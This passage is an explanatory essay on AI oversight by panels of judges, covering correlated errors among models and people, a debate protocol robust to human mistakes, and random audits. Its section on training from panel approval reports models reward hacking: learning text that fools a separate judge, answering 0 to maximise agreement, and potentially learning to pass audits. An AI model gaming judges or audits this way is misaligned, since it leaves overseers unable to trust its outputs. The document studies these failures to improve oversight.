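Using models from different companies reduces the overlap in errors only a little. In Kim and colleagues' data, pairs of models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often than other pairs, by 2.2 percentage points on the four-option questions and 6.6 on the others. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average error correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The three most similar pairs all came from different companies, and the most similar was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel made up of the best judge from each family was worth 1.9 effective votes, fewer than the full panel.

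Using a different type of model may not help much either, because it can share the other overseers' blind spots. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 graded items on which Jev, the decision model that writes no text, was most confidently wrong. Three ordinary language models repeated Jev's error in 96% of their verdicts on these items, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The results were similar for a second decision model, at 86.5% compared with 48%. Some of these errors are debatable, because among the items rated by several people, most of Jev's confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed.

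Adding people is more promising. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. But the study treated the answer most people gave as the right one, so an error most people shared would have counted as correct. It also leaves open whether mixed panels of people and models would do better. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, human raters were more accurate than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about, but that doesn't show they would have caught the mistakes it was confident about.

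### People who trust the answer they are checking

People can also share errors with the AI system they are overseeing. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer, researched online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

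Half the participants also received suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up. They got 73% of the questions right, and the others got 74%, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. The suggestions may have been too weak to help. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

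Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A non-expert who finds nothing against a wrong answer about surgery may not know where to look.

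Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, which found that people using an unreliable AI assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. On MMLU, the test of factual knowledge, participants were most often right when they didn't talk to the assistant, and each extra message they sent was associated with about 7% lower odds of a right answer. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer on the rest, which would raise accuracy without anyone detecting a mistake in the assistant's reasoning. People probably also sent more messages about harder questions, so the messages may have done no harm. The pattern didn't appear on QuALITY, the reading test.

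Reviewers on a panel can all make the same error by deferring to the same source. If five reviewers read an AI agent's explanation of why its payment code is safe, and each accepts it after failing to find a problem, their five votes largely repeat the agent's own verdict. The company could reduce this risk by having at least one reviewer work out how the code should handle a slow reply before reading the explanation. It could also have reviewers say what they would expect to see if the code were unsafe, then look for it. Recchia and colleagues tested neither remedy.

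### Arguments that survive some human errors

Debate has the same weakness, because it ends with a person's judgement. In a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, the UK's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, proposes a way to allow for errors that people make consistently. It assumes that people answer at most a small share ε of questions wrongly but that nobody knows which ones. The protocol has four steps:

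1. One AI system, the defender, argues that a claim is true, and another, the challenger, argues that it is false.
2. Before they begin, the challenger fixes a rule that picks out human answers it may overrule.
3. The rule may pick out no more than a share ε of questions.
4. Whenever the debate depends on a human answer that the rule picks out, the challenger replaces it with any answer it likes.

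If both systems play perfectly, the defender can win only with an argument that would still hold if people were wrong about any set of questions of that size. Suppose people answer 50 questions in a debate about the payment code and ε is 2%, so the challenger can overrule one answer. If the defender relies only on an engineer's judgement that the provider ignores repeated charges, the challenger overrules it and wins. If another engineer has also confirmed that the new code never resends a charge, either safeguard is enough, so overruling one answer doesn't change the conclusion.

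The rule would be far too long to write down, so the post suggests using a saved copy of the challenger, like the copies in cross-examination. Whenever a question for a person comes up, the copy indicates whether to overrule the answer, and then returns to its saved state. The organisation tests the copy on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many answers. The copy must have worked out a great deal in advance, which UK AISI acknowledges could be very hard. It is also unclear how much of the guarantee still holds when the systems have limited abilities.

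The number of answers the challenger may overrule depends on which questions are used to measure ε. In the example, 2% of the debate's 50 questions is one answer. But if the company measures the 2% over the 10,000 questions that its engineers answer in a year, the challenger may overrule 200, which is enough to replace every human answer in the debate. It could then defeat any claim that relies on those answers, even a true one. A commenter on the post made a similar point, asking whether the challenger could choose its rule after learning the topic and use its whole allowance on the few answers that matter.

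A low error rate on ordinary questions also gives little reassurance, because trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that people rarely encounter and often get wrong. Researchers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

Estimating ε is also hard. Another objection in the comments was that many of the questions have no known answer to check people's answers against. The reply's suggestion was to give some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, which would reveal the errors that extra effort can correct. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. In that case, ε would be roughly the highest value at which the system is still useful rather than an estimate of how often people are wrong.

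A panel can use the same idea without running a debate. After the overseers agree on the sub-answers, someone can identify each one that would reverse the verdict if it were wrong. These are the most worth checking, even though nobody disputes them.

### Training on the panel's approval

Training a model on a panel's verdicts can make shared errors more common, because the model learns to produce more of what the panel approves. Mistakes that at least one overseer notices receive less reward and become rarer, while mistakes that no overseer notices receive the same reward as right answers. Unnoticed mistakes may even receive more reward than right answers if the panel sometimes rejects right answers that look unusual.

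Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, 20% are wrong in a way that some judge notices, and 10% are wrong in a way that no judge notices. The panel approves 80% of the right answers, none of the noticed errors, and all of the unnoticed ones. In each round of training, each kind of answer becomes more or less common in proportion to how often the panel approves it.

| | Right answers | Shared errors | Panel approves |
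|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 10% | 66% |
| After 1 round | 85% | 15% | 83% |
| After 5 rounds | 70% | 30% | 86% |
| After 10 rounds | 43% | 57% | 91% |

Accuracy first rises because the noticeable errors disappear, then falls while approval keeps rising. If the panel had also approved every right answer, shared errors would have levelled off at 12.5%. The fall in accuracy therefore depends on the panel approving some wrong answers more reliably than right ones.

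Experiments with majority votes show a similar pattern. A model answers each question many times, and the developer treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the answers that match it, so the model is in effect a panel judging its own work. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues mathematically that this training converges on whichever answer the model already assigns the highest probability, right or wrong. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that models trained this way can improve at first and then collapse.

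*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on AIME 2025 problems, rewarding it for matching its own majority answer, which was nearly always wrong. The share of its answers that matched the majority rose towards 100%, while its accuracy fell to zero. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained on science questions that learned to give 0 as its final answer to unrelated problems, such as how much sucrose a solution needs and how fast a wheel can turn. Its reasoning contained the right answers, but ending with 0 guaranteed that its answers agreed, so it received the full reward.

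Agreement also rises when a model learns the right answers, so a rise alone doesn't indicate a problem. But *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement rose much faster under voting than when the developer rewarded correct answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities were far more common on harder tests, so the method is least reliable where people most need help with oversight.

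Training on votes can still work well when the errors have little in common. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to models learning from hundreds of questions at once. Training on a question contributes less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, so a wrong label matters little unless many wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

One test compared the direction in which a set of rewards would change a model with the direction produced by rewards for correct answers. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative score means they are partly opposite. When a random 20% of the rewards were reversed, the score stayed at about 1. When a single rule based on answer length determined which 20% to reverse, the score fell to 0.29, and when such a rule reversed 31%, it fell to −0.13. A panel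 whose judges all prefer longer answers could therefore do much more damage than one that makes as many mistakes at random.

The majority votes scored about 1 on all five models tested, so the wrong majorities had no common direction. Training on majority votes raised the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as training on correct answers (26.2). However, it raised the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 for training on correct answers. Training on the votes mostly taught the model to give its majority answer more consistently, which leaves fewer disagreements to reveal the remaining errors. These were short training runs with one model. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail on widely held misconceptions and when training repeats the same questions many times. Such repetition may explain the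 collapse on AIME's 30 problems.

AI judges raise the same concern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, finds that they err mostly by accepting bad work. In one medical experiment it describes, a weak judge gave a model credit for more and more criteria the model hadn't met. These errors rose from 39% to 65% of newly credited criteria during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. In another experiment, models trained with judges that reason before they answer learned to write text that also fooled the separate judge used as the standard, with a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing test. Adding a second judge therefore doesn't protect against these errors if the same tricks work on it.

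Discarding the answers on which judges disagree, as *Judging the Judges* does, can't remove an answer that every judge wrongly accepts. Even researchers who measure these problems often rely on a panel of judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the consensus of three models as its standard, each of which agrees with the other two 95% to 97% of the time. Because any error the three models share would distort the results, the researchers also compared the panel's verdicts with those of medical and science experts.

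### Auditing a random sample

The most direct way to find shared errors is to check a random sample of unanimous verdicts as if the panel had disagreed, either by breaking down the question or by asking an expert. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the two judges agreed on 800 and were both wrong on 100 of those. If the company audits 50 of the 800, it should find about six errors (50 × 100/800), although any number from 2 to 11 would be unsurprising.

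The audit leaves about 94 shared errors in place, so it is mainly useful for estimating how often unanimous verdicts are wrong. With six errors in 50 verdicts, the estimated error rate is 12%, with a plausible range of roughly 5% to 24%. The company can use this estimate to decide whether to keep accepting unanimous verdicts without a check.

That decision depends on the cost of a mistake. At the payment company, a thorough check costs a hundredth as much as a serious bug, so checking every change the reviewers approve is worthwhile if more than about 1% of them contain such a bug. An error rate of 12% would clearly justify the checks, and to skip them the company would need evidence that the rate is below 1%.

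By the rule of three, if n randomly chosen verdicts contain no errors, one can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n.

| Audits without an error | Error rate is below about |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 1% of verdicts were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random audits would be only about 5% (0.99<sup>300</sup>). Random audits are therefore good at detecting common errors, but it takes many of them to rule out rare ones.

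The audit also has to be more accurate than ordinary decomposition. If decomposition gives the right answer 90% of the time, it will contradict the panel on about five or six of the six wrong verdicts in the sample, but also on about four of the 44 right ones. The company would see about ten apparent errors and estimate the error rate at 20% instead of 12%. An expert or a test should settle each contradiction before the company counts it as an error.

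A company can also audit verdicts that look risky. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) ranks a panel's verdicts by risk without using any correct answers. A verdict ranks as riskier if the panel's preference is weak, if a judge's confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' answers would predict, or if the judges' probabilities change when researchers swap the order of the answers or reword the instructions. In one case, every judge chose the same wrong chatbot reply, but the verdict was unusually sensitive to the order of the replies.

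On verdicts where at least 80% of judges agreed, this ranking separated right from wrong better than four simpler scores on all five test sets. Among the half of all verdicts with the lowest risk scores, 14.7% were still wrong on average, compared with 17.4% when the best of the simpler scores was used. Ba and colleagues warn that a low risk score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict if the judges share a bias. The company should therefore keep the random sample and use it alone to estimate the error rate, since including verdicts chosen for their high risk would make the estimate too high.

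### When the auditors share the error

An audit finds only the errors that the auditors can recognise. If auditors catch half of the panel's errors, 300 audits that find no error show only that the true error rate is below about 2%. Auditors who share the panel's mistake will miss it however many audits they do. Physicists in 1880 auditing the verdict that the aether exists would probably have confirmed it every time.

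Auditors therefore need evidence or expertise that the panel lacked. For code, that could be a test on the provider's system or a record of which changes later caused an incident. Confirmation bias is also a risk, so auditors shouldn't know that the panel was unanimous. The company can mix unanimous cases with ones that split the panel, and ask auditors the original question without showing them anyone's answer.

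Planting known errors among the cases is another way to estimate how many the auditors catch. If they find 15 of 20 planted bugs, they probably miss about a quarter of similar ones. The test doesn't measure how well they catch kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant. Later outcomes can reveal those mistakes, so they are valuable even though they arrive slowly.

A developer that trains a model on the panel's verdicts should repeat the audits during training, because the rate of shared errors can change as the model learns. If the panel agrees more often but the audits show no improvement in accuracy, the model may be learning to give answers that the judges accept whether or not they are correct. The developer must also keep the audit results out of the reward, or the model could learn to pass the audits in the same way.
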